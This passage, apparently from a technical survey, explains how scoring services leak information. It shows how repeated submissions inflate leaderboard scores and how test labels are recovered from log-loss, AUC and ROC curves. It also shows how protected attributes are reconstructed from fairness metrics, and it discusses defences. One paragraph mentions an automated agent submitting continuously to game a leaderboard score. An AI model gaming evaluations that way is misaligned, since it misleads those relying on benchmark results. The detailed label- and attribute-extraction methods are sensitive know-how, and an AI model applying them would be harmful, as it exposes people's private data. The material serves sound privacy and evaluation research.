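2 × max( √(b/(mn)), b/n ), where b = k ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ)

The proof resembles that of the counting bound. Any fixed list is very unlikely to score far above 1/m on random labels. After seeing k scores, the attacker can choose among at most (n + 1)ᵏ final lists, too few to make a very high score likely.

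When k is small compared with n/m, the square-root term is larger, and the attacker needs at least m/2 times as many submissions for the same gain as with two classes. That factor grows faster than the information in each label, which is at most log₂ m bits. For full recovery, the counting bound does grow in proportion to log₂ m. With 50,000 cases, it is about 3,200 submissions for two classes and 31,900 for 1,000 classes, ten times as many.

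Feldman and colleagues had two attacks, and neither was entirely satisfactory. The weighted vote is easy to compute, but the gain they could prove for it was smaller than the upper bound allows. The other attack recovers part of the test set exactly and is close to the bound for larger k, but finding the labels that fit the scores can take impractically long. Acharya and Suresh closed the gap the same year. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are:

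| Result | Gain over 1/m | Practical to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for any attack (Feldman and colleagues) | max( √(k/(mn)), k/n ) | |
| Weighted vote (Feldman and colleagues) | √(k/(m²n)) | Yes |
| Partial recovery (Feldman and colleagues) | k/n | Not in general |
| Acharya and Suresh | max( √(k/(mn)), k/n ) | Yes |

When the number of submissions, k, is small, Acharya and Suresh's method is simpler than boosting. The attacker divides the cases into k − 1 blocks and considers only two of the classes, A and B. The first submission predicts B everywhere, and each later one switches one more block to A. If the score rises, that block has more cases of A than of B. The final list labels each block with whichever of the two classes is more common in it.

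With 10,000 cases, 501 submissions and blocks of 20, this method raises accuracy from 50% to about 58.8% when there are two classes. With ten classes, a block contains on average two cases of each class and about 2.8 of the more common of A and B, so accuracy rises from 10% to about 13.9%. This gain is smaller than the two-class gain by a factor of 2.3, close to the theoretical √5.

When k is larger, Acharya and Suresh use random predictions on part of the test set. For each case in that part, they compute the average score of the submissions that gave it each label, then choose the label with the highest average. All submissions in both methods can be fixed in advance, so an attacker gains at most logarithmic factors by adapting them to earlier scores.

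Feldman and colleagues also measured how the number of classes, m, affects their weighted vote. On 100,000 simulated labels, the number of submissions it needed for a fixed gain grew roughly as m to the power 1.2 or 1.3, so ten times as many classes required 16 to 20 times as many submissions.

They then attacked ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes. A real attacker would not start from random guesses, so they gave theirs a standard model that was already right for 75.1% of the images. After 5,200 submissions, the gain depended on how the attack used the model:

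- Using the model's probabilities as a starting point for every image added 0.42 percentage points.
- Attacking only the 10,000 images about which the model was least confident added 1.44 points.
- Considering only the model's two most likely classes for each of those images added 3.0 points.

The best attack corrected about 1,500 images, or fewer than one for every three submissions. The theoretical bound does not explain this result, because for 5,200 submissions and 50,000 images it exceeds 100% and so excludes no possible outcome.

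The best attack also has less of an advantage over the simplest one than its design suggests. The model's second choice is correct for 10.2% of all images. Someone who tried that second choice on 5,200 random images, one per submission, would correct about 530 and gain roughly one point. Starting with the images where the model's confidence is lowest would probably narrow the gap further.

### Test-set reuse in practice

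Most people who submit repeatedly to a benchmark are trying to build a better model. If they fixed all k models before seeing any score, the largest error in the accuracies measured on n test cases would grow only like √(log k / n). The more their submissions respond to earlier scores, the closer that error can get to √(k/n). For 5,000 models and 50,000 cases, the two figures are about 0.013 and 0.32, ignoring constants.

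The evidence suggests that ordinary use stays much closer to the smaller one. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 scored submissions from 200 teams. The public leaderboard used 3,600 cases and the final ranking another 8,400. Among the 50 leading submissions, public scores were generally slightly worse than final scores, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Random splits of the final test data produced differences large enough that chance could explain this gap. They also mention many complaints on Kaggle's forums about inflated public scores, so this contest may not be typical.

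Older benchmarks have also remained reliable despite repeated use. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on ImageNet's test set, and Feldman and colleagues estimate that tuning has probably added thousands more evaluations. Yet when Recht and colleagues collected new test images by the same procedure, the best models generalized to them fairly well. Acharya and Suresh describe ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits) as largely immune to this kind of overfitting.

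The number of classes can be only part of the reason. CIFAR-10 and MNIST have ten classes, which reduces the possible gain by a factor of little more than two compared with a two-class problem. Blum and Hardt suggest that people's habits also help, because someone who uses the test score only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best ignores most of the information in it. Their scoring rule, the Ladder, would withhold much the same information. The leading entries in the photo contest also made many of the same mistakes, so their scores revealed less than the scores of 50 unrelated lists would have.

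Neither habit protects a test set from someone who sets out to exploit it, or from an automated agent that submits continuously and optimises only the score. These studies date from 2019 or earlier, and their evidence on ordinary use comes from human researchers and contestants, so they don't show how agents behave. The formulas do show how much the number of submissions matters. The 200 teams in the photo contest made 1,785 submissions, an average of about nine each. In a two-class contest of the same size that reported accuracy, combining nine random lists by weighted vote would raise a score of 50% by about two points. A single agent that made all 1,785 submissions could raise it by about 25 points.

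## Recovering test labels from log-loss, AUC and ROC curves

A single log-loss score can be enough to recover every test label, provided the service reports enough digits. The attacker chooses how much each case adds to the score, so each of the 2ⁿ ways to label n cases can produce a different value. A single accuracy score has too few possible values to distinguish them all.

### Every label from one log-loss score

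The attack of Aggarwal and colleagues is easiest to follow in terms of odds. If the attacker predicts that case i is positive with probability pᵢ, the odds are vᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). The prediction then gives a probability of vᵢ/(1 + vᵢ) to the label 1 and 1/(1 + vᵢ) to the label 0. Multiplying the log-loss by −n and taking the exponential gives the product of the probabilities given to the true labels:

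exp(−n × log-loss) = (product of vᵢ over the positive cases) / (product of 1 + vᵢ over all cases)

The attacker chose the odds and therefore knows the denominator, T. Multiplying both sides by T leaves

product of the odds of the positive cases = T × exp(−n × log-loss)

If the predicted odds are distinct primes, the product of the odds for the positive cases is a whole number that factors into primes in only one way, and those primes identify the positive cases.

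Take three cases with odds of 2, 3 and 5, which means predictions of 2/3, 3/4 and 5/6. Here T = 3 × 4 × 6 = 72. If the service returns a log-loss of 0.658, the attacker calculates 72 × exp(−3 × 0.658) ≈ 10 = 2 × 5, so the labels are 1, 0 and 1. Each of the other seven labelings would have produced a different score:

| Labels | Product of odds | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.426 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.195 |
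| 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 1.059 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 5 | 0.889 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 6 | 0.828 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 10 | 0.658 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 15 | 0.523 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 30 | 0.292 |

The attacker only has to check which of the chosen primes divide the large unknown number, without factoring it from scratch. This takes very little computation even for a long list of cases, but it is difficult to get enough numerical precision.

### How many labels a printed score can hold

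A score can identify n binary labels only if it has at least 2ⁿ distinguishable values. Contest services often force every submitted probability into a range such as 10⁻¹⁵ to 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, as Whitehill (2017) notes in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*. The highest possible log-loss is then −ln 10⁻¹⁵ = 34.5, which allows about 3.5 million different scores at five decimals. Since 2²¹ is 2.1 million and 2²² is 4.2 million, a five-decimal score can identify at most 21 labels.

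Prime odds don't reach this limit, because their scores are unevenly spaced. With seven cases and the odds 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, one labeling gives the product 2 × 3 × 7 × 17 = 714 and another gives 5 × 11 × 13 = 715, so their log-losses differ by only 0.0002. Five decimals still separate all 1,024 labelings of ten cases when the odds are the first ten primes. With the first 19 primes, they cannot separate all 524,288 labelings of 19 cases, because the scores span only about 302,000 five-decimal values.

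Odds that are powers of two use the available digits better. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) sets the odds to 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, each the square of the one before. Their base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the logarithm of the product is a whole number whose binary digits are the labels. For example, a value of 13 = 1 + 4 + 8 means that the first, third and fourth cases are positive. The possible scores are evenly spaced, and raising all the odds to the same small power reduces the spacing. If neighbouring scores are one printed step apart, a five-decimal log-loss can encode 18 labels before the last prediction reaches the 10⁻¹⁵ limit.

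A second metric can distinguish between sets of labels that give the same log-loss. In an example from the same 2020 paper, three cases have predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The labels 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1 give the same log-loss, as do 1, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1. AUC distinguishes the two sets in each pair because it is undefined when all the labels are the same. The predictions look ordinary, so a passive reader who knew them could also work out the labels, but only for a very small test set. By the counting argument, two five-digit figures cannot identify more than 33 labels.

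### Recovering labels in batches

For larger test sets, the attacker recovers a few labels per submission. The attacker predicts 0.5 for each case in later batches, which adds ln 2 ≈ 0.693 to the total loss whatever the label. Cases from earlier batches get their known labels as predictions and add almost nothing. The attacker subtracts these amounts from the total and decodes the current batch's labels from the remainder.

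Averaging limits the size of a batch. In a test set of 1,000 cases, a step of 0.00001 in the average is a step of 0.01 in the total, and the label of a single case can change the total by at most 34.5. The table shows how many two-class labels an attacker with evenly spaced scores can recover per submission:

| Cases in the test set | Five decimals | Three decimals | Two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
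| 512 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 2 | None guaranteed |

When log-loss is reported to five decimals, recovering 1,000 labels takes 84 submissions. With accuracy, no method can do it in fewer than 101, and the best known designs need roughly 200. Log-loss therefore requires fewer than half as many submissions as those designs, but its advantage is much smaller than it appears from the single-score attack.

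Whitehill carried out a batch attack in the 2017 Intel & MobileODT Cervical Cancer Screening competition on Kaggle. Contestants had to sort 512 test images into three classes, and Kaggle returned the log-loss on all 512 up to five times a day. To choose predictions for a batch, Whitehill tried about 10,000 random sets and kept the one whose possible scores were furthest apart. This worked for batches of four and later six, but he found no usable set for seven. After 98 rounds he had every label and a log-loss of 0.00000. This put him fourth out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard, tied with several others, although he had never trained a classifier or downloaded the images.

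These 512 images made up only a quarter of the test set used for the final ranking. Whitehill submitted equal probabilities for the rest and finished 225th.

A more systematic choice of predictions would have made the attack faster. With three classes, the attacker can choose predictions so that each image adds zero, one or two times a different power of three to the total. The base-3 digits of the total then give the labels. If the service reported five decimals, as the score of 0.00000 suggests, each batch could have held eight images and 64 submissions would have been enough.

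Whitehill adapted the attack to contests that score only a hidden part of the test set, and simulated it with 2,048 cases in three classes, of which the service scored 512. The attacker starts by giving every class a probability of one-third, which produces a log-loss of ln 3 = 1.0986, and then changes the prediction for one case. If the score moves, the service is scoring that case, and the size of the move indicates how many cases it scores in all. The attacker then probes four cases at a time, allowing for the possibility that some of them don't count. The results depended heavily on the number of decimals:

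| Decimals in the score | Inferred labels that were correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% |
| 3 | 59.4% |
| 4 | 78.7% |
| 5 | 93.6% |

Guessing would get 33.3% right. The figures at one and two decimals are low partly because the batch size was fixed. An attacker who saw such coarse scores could use smaller batches and more submissions.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested prime odds on a simulated service that returned scores in double precision, the standard computer format with about 16 significant digits. A single submission recovered every label for up to ten cases and failed completely above 47. They then used batches of five on four real datasets:

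| Dataset | Labels | Correct after one submission | Correct after n/5 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 48.9% | 100% |
| Banknote authentication | 1,372 | 44.5% | 100% |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 569 | 34.5% | 100% |
| Haberman's survival data | 306 | 26.5% | 100% |

Decoding all 25,000 IMDB labels took 53 milliseconds, but this attack would fail on a leaderboard that shows the average loss to five decimals. With the odds 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the closest total losses differ by 0.047, while a change of 0.00001 in the average over 25,000 reviews is a change of 0.25 in the total. An attacker would need more widely spaced odds.

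### More classes and other loss functions

Prime odds work for any number of classes if the attacker uses powers of primes. With K classes, the attacker gives case i probabilities proportional to 1, qᵢ, qᵢ², …, qᵢᴷ⁻¹, where qᵢ is a prime used only for that case. For example, with two cases, three classes and the primes 2 and 3, the predictions are (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) and (1/13, 3/13, 9/13). A log-loss of 0.810 gives 7 × 13 × exp(−2 × 0.810) ≈ 18 = 2¹ × 3², so the first case belongs to the second class and the second case to the third.

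Recovery needs more numerical precision when there are more classes, because there are more possible labelings to distinguish. In simulations with two to ten classes, Aggarwal and colleagues found that recovery in double precision failed at shorter list lengths as the number of classes grew.

Other losses allow the same kind of attack. In *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Scores*, Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues show that a single score can determine every label if the attacker can find predictions that give each labeling a different loss. This is possible for squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. It is impossible for the share of wrong predictions when each prediction is itself a label, because all labelings that differ from the submission in exactly one place get the same score.

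For services that accept only a trained model, the same paper describes a small neural network that ignores its input and always outputs the numbers the attacker wants. If the service runs this network on each case separately, every case gets the same odds, and the attacker can learn only how many cases are positive from the score. To recover individual labels from such a service, the attacker needs a model that gives different cases different predictions, such as one that derives the odds from some detail of the input.

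### When the service adds noise

If every returned score may be wrong by up to τ, the attacker needs possible scores that are more than 2τ apart. Aggarwal and colleagues achieve this with the odds

vᵢ = 3 to the power (2ⁱ × n × τ)

A positive label in position i then lowers the log-loss by 2ⁱ × τ × ln 3, and neighbouring scores are about 2.2τ apart.

Suppose there are three cases and the error is at most 0.1. Odds of 1.93, 3.74 and 13.97 give predictions of 0.659, 0.789 and 0.933. The eight possible log-losses run from 1.779 down to 0.241 in steps of 0.220, and a label of 1 lowers the loss by one step for the first case, two for the second and four for the third. If the service returns 0.75, the nearest possible value is 0.681, which is five steps below the highest. Five is 1 + 4, so the first and third labels are 1 and the second is 0. With the prime odds 2, 3 and 5, the two closest scores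 are only 0.061 apart, so an error of 0.1 could lead to the wrong labels.

Aggarwal and colleagues decode the score by comparing it with every possible labeling, so each extra label doubles the time. Even spacing makes this search unnecessary, because the attacker can count the steps and write the number in binary, as in the example.

With unlimited precision, this method would tolerate any amount of noise, but the odds it requires soon become enormous. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for an attack that uses a single score. The table shows the longest lists that they always recovered in double precision from one noisy score. The last column gives the longest lists that the same formula allows when the service limits probabilities to the range from 10⁻¹⁵ to 1 − 10⁻¹⁵:

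| Largest error in the score | Recovered in double precision | Possible with limited probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12 labels | 8 labels |
| 0.1 | 8 labels | 5 labels |
| 1 | 6 labels | 3 labels |

These lists make up the whole test set. Noise protects labels much better in a larger set, because an error of τ in the average over n cases is an error of nτ in the total. The label of one case can change the total by at most 34.5, and the attacker can be certain of that label only if the change exceeds 2nτ. A single submission can therefore reveal a label with certainty only in test sets of up to about 1,700 cases when errors can reach 0.01, or about 170 cases when they can reach 0.1.

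*Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Scores* extends the noisy attack to more than two classes. Its experiments use data on Titanic passengers (2,201 records, two classes), iris flowers (150 records, three classes) and satellite images of soil (6,430 records, six classes). The number of labels that one score could reveal fell as the noise or the number of classes increased. The attack recovered every Titanic label through repeated submissions, and seems to have needed about 220 when errors were at most 0.0001 and 550 when they were at most 1.

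The second Titanic figure does not apply to an ordinary leaderboard. An error of 1 in an average over all 2,201 passengers is an error of 2,201 in the total, far more than any single prediction could overcome. The simulation must have scored each small batch separately, and a real service would do that only if it let the attacker choose which cases to score.

Noise can also grow with the score. If the error is at most 1/64 of the true log-loss, Aggarwal and colleagues can recover four labels at a time, again given enough precision. Their method fails when the error can reach a quarter of the score.

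An attack using squared error needs a much more accurate score than one using log-loss. The label of one case can change the average squared error by at most 1/n, so the attacker cannot be certain of every label if the score is off by more than 1/(2n), which is 0.0005 for 1,000 cases.

### What an AUC reveals

The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so the attacker cannot assign each case a weight as with log-loss. The attacker can still learn a lot from it about a small test set. Whitehill gives an example with four cases, predictions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and a returned AUC of 0.75. One positive and three negatives, or the reverse, would form three positive-negative pairs, and no number of correctly ordered pairs out of three gives 0.75. So there must be two positives and two negatives, with the positive ranked higher in three of the four pairs. From the lowest prediction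 to the highest, the only arrangement with one reversed pair is negative, positive, negative, positive. In the original order, the labels are 1, 0, 1 and 0. A perfect AUC of 1 would have revealed less, because three labelings produce it.

Contestants who have very accurate guesses and know the exact class counts can use an attack by Whitehill that counts reversed pairs, in which a negative ranks above a positive. Suppose there are 55 positives and 45 negatives, and the AUC is 0.985 to three decimals. Then at most 38 of the 2,475 positive-negative pairs are reversed. If one of the seven lowest-ranked cases were positive, at least 39 negatives would rank above it, more than the 38 allowed, so all seven must be negative. By the same reasoning, the 17 highest-ranked cases must all be positive.

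This attack is useful only when the AUC is extremely high. With 60 positives and 140 negatives, the AUC must exceed about 0.983 before the attacker can identify even one negative with certainty, and about 0.993 to identify one positive.

Whitehill's other attack does not require the class counts. The attacker lists every labeling that would give the reported AUC and weights each by its probability under the attacker's own model. Each case's new predicted probability is the weighted share of these labelings in which it is positive. In simulations with 16 cases, resubmitting these probabilities raised the AUC slightly on average, with the clearest gains when the original AUC was near 0.5. The method must check all 2ⁿ labelings of n cases, or 65,536 for 16 cases, so it quickly becomes impractical as the number of cases grows.

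Whitehill proved that for any AUC strictly between 0 and 1, the number of labelings that fit it grows exponentially along certain sequences of test-set sizes, so listing only those labelings is little help. *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth* (2017) gives an exact count for every size. It starts with all the negatives ranked below all the positives, so there are no reversed pairs. Each time a positive swaps places with the negative just below it, the number of reversed pairs rises by one. The number of labelings with d reversed pairs therefore equals the number of ways to divide d swaps among the positives, where no positive makes more swaps than any positive ranked below it, or more swaps than there are negatives.

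The number of labelings that fit a given AUC does not always rise with the size of the test set. An AUC of 2/3 fits four labelings of five cases but only three labelings of six, because six cases can form 5, 8 or 9 positive-negative pairs and only 9 is divisible by three. A small test set with an unusual AUC can therefore leave the attacker very few possible labelings. This advantage disappears in larger sets. For 60 positives and 140 negatives with distinct predictions, an AUC of 0.875 fits about 10³¹ labelings.

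Repeated submissions make the AUC much more dangerous. If the service accepts ties, the attacker can give one case a high prediction and all the others the same lower one. The AUC is then ½ + 1/(2 × number of positives) if the case is positive, and ½ − 1/(2 × number of negatives) if it is negative. For the 200 patients, these values are 0.5083 and 0.4964. The attacker can tell the label from whether the AUC is above or below ½, work out the class counts from the size of the difference, and recover all n labels in n submissions. Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues mention a 2019 paper in which Whitehill also recovers every label from AUC scores, in at most 2n submissions.

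An attacker who has already learned the class counts can use the AUC to find how many positives a group contains by scoring the whole group above the rest. Accuracy gives the same information, so the counterfeit-coin designs for accuracy also work with the AUC.

### What an ROC curve reveals

An ROC curve can contain every label, whereas the AUC reduces the curve to one number. To draw an empirical curve, an analyst sorts the cases from highest to lowest score and lowers the threshold past one case at a time. Each positive moves the curve up by one divided by the number of positives, and each negative moves it right by one divided by the number of negatives. If no two cases share a score, a reader can recover the labels in score order from the sequence of steps, and the class counts from the step sizes.

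Matthews and Harel examine the risk in *An Examination of Data Confidentiality and Disclosure Issues*, their 2013 study of published ROC curves. They begin with ten records, each with a test score and a disease status:

| Test score | Disease | Step of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.98 | Yes | Up |
| 2.71 | Yes | Up |
| 1.50 | Yes | Up |
| 1.32 | No | Right |
| 1.05 | No | Right |
| 0.61 | Yes | Up |
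| 0.53 | No | Right |
| 0.51 | Yes | Up |
| −0.20 | No | Right |
| −1.85 | No | Right |

Suppose an attacker has the curve and every record except the one with a score of 0.61. Each upward step is 0.2 high and each sideways step is 0.2 wide, so there are five people with the disease and five without. Only four of the nine known records are of people with the disease, so the missing person must have it. Comparing the known records with the curve shows that the extra upward step falls between the scores of 1.05 and 0.53, so the attacker also learns that the missing score is in that range.

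In their simulation with ten missing records, Matthews and Harel used a random search to find values consistent with the ROC curve. They recovered all ten disease statuses and estimated eight of the test scores to within 0.05. Their estimates of the two lowest scores were far off, at −6.69 and −8.98 instead of −1.59 and −2.26. An ROC curve determines only the order of the scores, so estimates can be close only where known records lie on both sides. The two lowest scores probably had no known record below them.

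An attacker who knows everyone's test scores but none of their diagnoses, such as a laboratory that ran the test, can rank the people by score and read their diagnoses from the steps of the ROC curve. If the publication lists the threshold for each point, the attacker needs only one person's score to learn that person's diagnosis. In the example, recall rises from 0.6 to 0.8 when the threshold reaches 0.61, so the person with that score has the disease.

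Tied scores hide some of this information. When several cases share a score, the curve moves past all of them in one diagonal step, which shows how many are positive but not which ones. The classifier for the 200 patients outputs only two distinct probabilities, so its curve reveals no more than its confusion matrix.

Most readers see the ROC curve as an image, not a list of points. Matthews and Harel (2015) studied this case in *Examining statistical disclosure issues involving digital images of ROC curves*. How much a reader can recover depends on the size of the steps in the image. On a plot 500 pixels wide and high, 60 positives and 140 negatives with distinct scores would produce steps about 8 pixels high and 3.6 pixels wide, which are large enough to measure. With 5,000 cases in each class, ten steps would fit in a single pixel, and the image would show only roughly how the classes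 are distributed along the ranking.

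## Recovering protected attributes from fairness metrics

A fairness metric compares how a model treats two groups of people, so its value depends on who belongs to which group. An attacker who can request this value can recover people's sex or race much as they would recover test labels.

The most likely attacker is a developer inside the organisation. Lenders, for example, are not allowed to ask about race when deciding on credit, but they have to prove that their decisions don't discriminate. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) describes how institutions split the work between developers, who build models without seeing protected attributes, and a compliance team, which holds the full data. The developers send each model to the compliance team, which reports how biased the model is on a test set. The developers know everything in the test set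 except the protected attribute. The compliance team therefore acts as a scoring service in which the hidden values are protected attributes instead of labels.

### What the metrics measure

Suppose the 200 patients are 120 men and 80 women, and the classifier treats them as follows:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All patients flagged | 45 of 120 (37.5%) | 20 of 80 (25.0%) |
| Ill patients flagged (recall) | 33 of 36 (91.7%) | 18 of 24 (75.0%) |
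| Healthy patients flagged (false positive rate) | 12 of 84 (14.3%) | 2 of 56 (3.6%) |

The statistical parity difference is the share of one group that the model flags minus the share of the other, here 0.375 − 0.250 = 0.125. It ignores the true labels. The equal opportunity difference is the gap in recall between the groups, here 0.167. Equalized odds is stricter and requires both recall and the false positive rate to be equal across groups. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) uses a relaxed version that allows the error rates to differ by up to δ. The classifier here meets this version only if δ is at least 0.167.

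A passive reader who knows the group sizes can turn the statistical parity difference into counts:

women among the flagged = (flagged / men − difference) / (1/men + 1/women)

With 65 patients flagged, this gives (0.5417 − 0.125) / 0.0208 = 20 flagged women. If the reader also knows who was flagged, the estimated chance that a flagged patient is a man rises from 60% to 69%. Someone who can choose the predictions learns much more.

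### One person at a time

The developer submits a model that flags a single patient. If that patient is a man, the model flags 1/120 of the men and none of the women, so the statistical parity difference is +0.0083. If the patient is a woman, it is −1/80, or −0.0125. The sign reveals the patient's sex, and the size reveals how many people are in that group. Rounding to two decimals doesn't hide the patient's sex, because the figures become +0.01 and −0.01.

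A compliance team might be suspicious of a model that flags only one person. Hamman and colleagues therefore suggest submitting an ordinary model and a copy that differs in one prediction, so that the two have almost the same accuracy. If the copy flags one more patient, the reported difference between men and women rises from 0.1250 to 0.1333 if that patient is a man and falls to 0.1125 if she is a woman. Repeating this for each of the n patients recovers all their attributes with about n queries.

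The equal opportunity difference also reveals patients' sex, but only for those who have the disease, because the calculation leaves out everyone else. If the team reports the size of a gap but not its direction, the developer can still sort people into two groups but can't tell directly which is which. The developer can usually work that out from the group sizes or from one person whose sex they already know.

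### Fewer queries with compressed sensing

Hamman and colleagues call their whole family of attacks Attribute-Reveal. One version needs far fewer queries when one group is small. It starts from the statistical parity difference that a model would have if everyone belonged to the larger group, which the developer can calculate without help. The reported figure differs from this only because of the people in the smaller group, each of whom shifts it by the model's output for them times the same known amount. The developer therefore needs to recover a list with one entry per person, in which the entry for everyone in the larger group is zero.

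Compressed sensing recovers a list that consists mostly of zeros from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Of all the lists that fit the reported figures, it picks the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value. The number of queries it needs grows in proportion to N₀ log(n/N₀), where N₀ is the size of the smaller group. N₀ has no strict limit, but the method saves fewer queries as the groups become closer in size.

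The models also have to vary randomly enough. Random yes-or-no predictions would work but would make the models useless as classifiers. The developer instead trains one good model that outputs probabilities, then makes variants by adding a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to each output. The metric is now the difference between the groups' average probabilities.

Hamman and colleagues tested this on Adult, a set of census records in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They kept only Black and White people, of whom 10.4% were Black. The table shows the share of people whose race the attack recovered, averaged over the two groups so that guessing scores 50%:

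| People in the test set | Queries | Race recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 63% |
| 100 | 40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 100% |

The 40 models had an average accuracy of 86.2% and differed little from one another, so their performance would not have revealed the attack.

The counterfeit-coin designs also work here, because the formula for counting women among the people flagged turns each answer into a count, just as a weighing does in the coin problem. For 1,000 people, these designs need fewer than the 400 queries listed in the table for compressed sensing. However, they require predictions that follow an artificial pattern, whereas the variants in Attribute-Reveal look like ordinary models.

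All these attacks require the developers to know whose data the compliance team uses for testing. A separate, secret test set would block them, though Hamman and colleagues warn that such a set may not represent the training population well.

### When the answer is only pass or fail

A compliance team could withhold the figure and say only whether a model is fair enough. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed a scheme like this in *A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection*. The developer generates many random models, a third party that holds the attributes returns the ones that pass, and the developer combines these into a final model.

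In *Inference Attack and Defense on the Distributed Private Fair Machine Learning Framework*, Hu and Lan (2020) attacked the framework by using integer programming to search for a set of protected attributes that matched every model's pass or fail result on the fairness check. With 300 models, the attack got about 21% of the attributes wrong, both for 500 communities in a crime dataset and for 1,000 people in a credit dataset.

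Hu and Lan don't report how well an attacker would do by assigning everyone to the larger group, so it is hard to say how much of the attack's success came from the replies. For the credit data, 300 yes-or-no replies contain at most 300 bits. If the 1,000 people had been evenly divided between the two groups, even an ideal attack would have got about 19% wrong. The actual attack is unlikely to have come so close to that limit, so uneven groups probably explain part of its success.

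Hu and Lan tried two defences. One adds noise before deciding whether a model passes, and the other chooses at random which models to return, favouring fairer ones. Either way, the search found no set of attributes that fitted all the replies, though an attack that allowed for some false replies might still work. The defences also made the final models less fair. On the crime data, the average statistical parity gap rose from 0.18 to about 0.26 with either defence.

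### Attribute-Conceal

Cryptography can hide protected attributes while a computer calculates a fairness metric, but the correct result still leaks them. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018) therefore argues that differential privacy is the better tool. The compliance team would add enough noise to each result to hide any one person's attribute.

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the metric, which is the most that changing one person's attribute can alter it. There are several ways to define this:

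- Global sensitivity is the worst case over all possible datasets. For the statistical parity difference it is 1/2 + 1/(n − 1), or 0.505 for 200 patients, because the smaller group might have only two members.
- Local sensitivity is the worst case for the actual dataset. With 120 men and 80 women it is 1/121 + 1/80 = 0.021. Noise on this scale would be much smaller, but the amount of noise could itself reveal something about the groups.
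- Smooth sensitivity lies between the two. For every possible dataset, the team takes the local sensitivity and multiplies it by e^(−βk), where k is the number of attributes that would have to change to get there from the actual dataset. The largest result is the smooth sensitivity. It changes only gradually from one dataset to the next, so the amount of noise gives little away.

Hamman and colleagues' defence, Attribute-Conceal, sets β to ε/(6m) for m queries. It adds noise from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large values, and sets the scale of the noise to 6/ε times the smooth sensitivity.

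For one query about the 200 patients with ε = 1, Attribute-Conceal has a smooth sensitivity of 0.021 and a noise scale of 0.125. Half the time, its error would be larger than the true difference, which is also 0.125. The standard method, Laplace noise scaled to the global sensitivity, would be off by more than 0.35 half the time. For 40 queries with the same total ε, Attribute-Conceal's noise scale rises to about 88, which is too large to be useful for a metric that lies between −1 and 1.

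The results on Adult look much better. These are for 100 people and 40 queries:

| ε | Average error, Attribute-Conceal | Average error, Laplace | Race recovered, Attribute-Conceal | Race recovered, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.660 | 55% | 57% |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.237 | 49% | 43% |
| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.028 | 67% | 47% |
| No noise | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The reported errors don't fit the method's own formula, so the real loss of accuracy is probably much larger than the table shows. With ten people in the smaller group and ε = 100, the noise scale should be about 0.27, so half the answers should be off by more than that, but the reported average error is 0.0007. If the reported figures were right, a team could answer 40 queries with an average error of about 0.01 and leave the attacker no better off than guessing.

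The privacy results also depend on the attack. At ε = 10, the formal guarantee gives almost no protection. Compressed sensing failed, scoring 49%, but another attack might succeed. Privacy is weakest for small groups. In simulations with 1,000 people and ε = 100, the attack scored 71% when the smaller group had ten members and 56% when it had 100. The answers were also less accurate for the smaller group.

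### Correcting a guess with the declared fairness level

*Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that recovers the protected attributes of people in the training data instead of the test set. The attacker can't ask for fairness metrics and knows only that the finished model meets a declared fairness standard. The attacker starts with a guess at each person's protected attribute, then changes the guesses as little as possible to make them consistent with that standard.

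Suppose a lender's model approves 50 of 100 applicants, and the lender declares that it approves men and women at the same rate. The attacker guesses that 50 applicants are men, 30 of them approved, and 50 are women, 20 of them approved. If the declaration is true, some guesses must be wrong. Relabeling ten approved men as women would make the rates equal, at 20 of 40 and 30 of 60. So would relabeling ten rejected women as men. To equalize the rates, the attacker changes the guesses it is least confident about. This tends to make the guesses more accurate, because guesses based on general patterns, such as men earning more, put too many men among the people a fair model approved.

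The correction is fast because only four kinds of change matter: relabeling a man as a woman or a woman as a man, among either the approved or the rejected. The program has to find only how many of each to make, which took less than a second on average.

The initial guess requires a lot of information. The attacker knows every other attribute and the true label of each person in the training data, and has a separate dataset of the same size that includes the protected attribute. Ferry and colleagues train a model on this second dataset to predict the attribute. One version of their attacker uses only these data, and a stronger version also sees the target model's predictions. The table gives the share of people whose attribute each step recovered when the target model satisfied statistical parity almost exactly:

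| Dataset and attribute | Guess without the model's predictions | Guess with the predictions | The second guess, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 80.8% | 81.4% | 85.8% |
| Texas public health coverage, age group | 86.1% | 86.0% | 87.5% |
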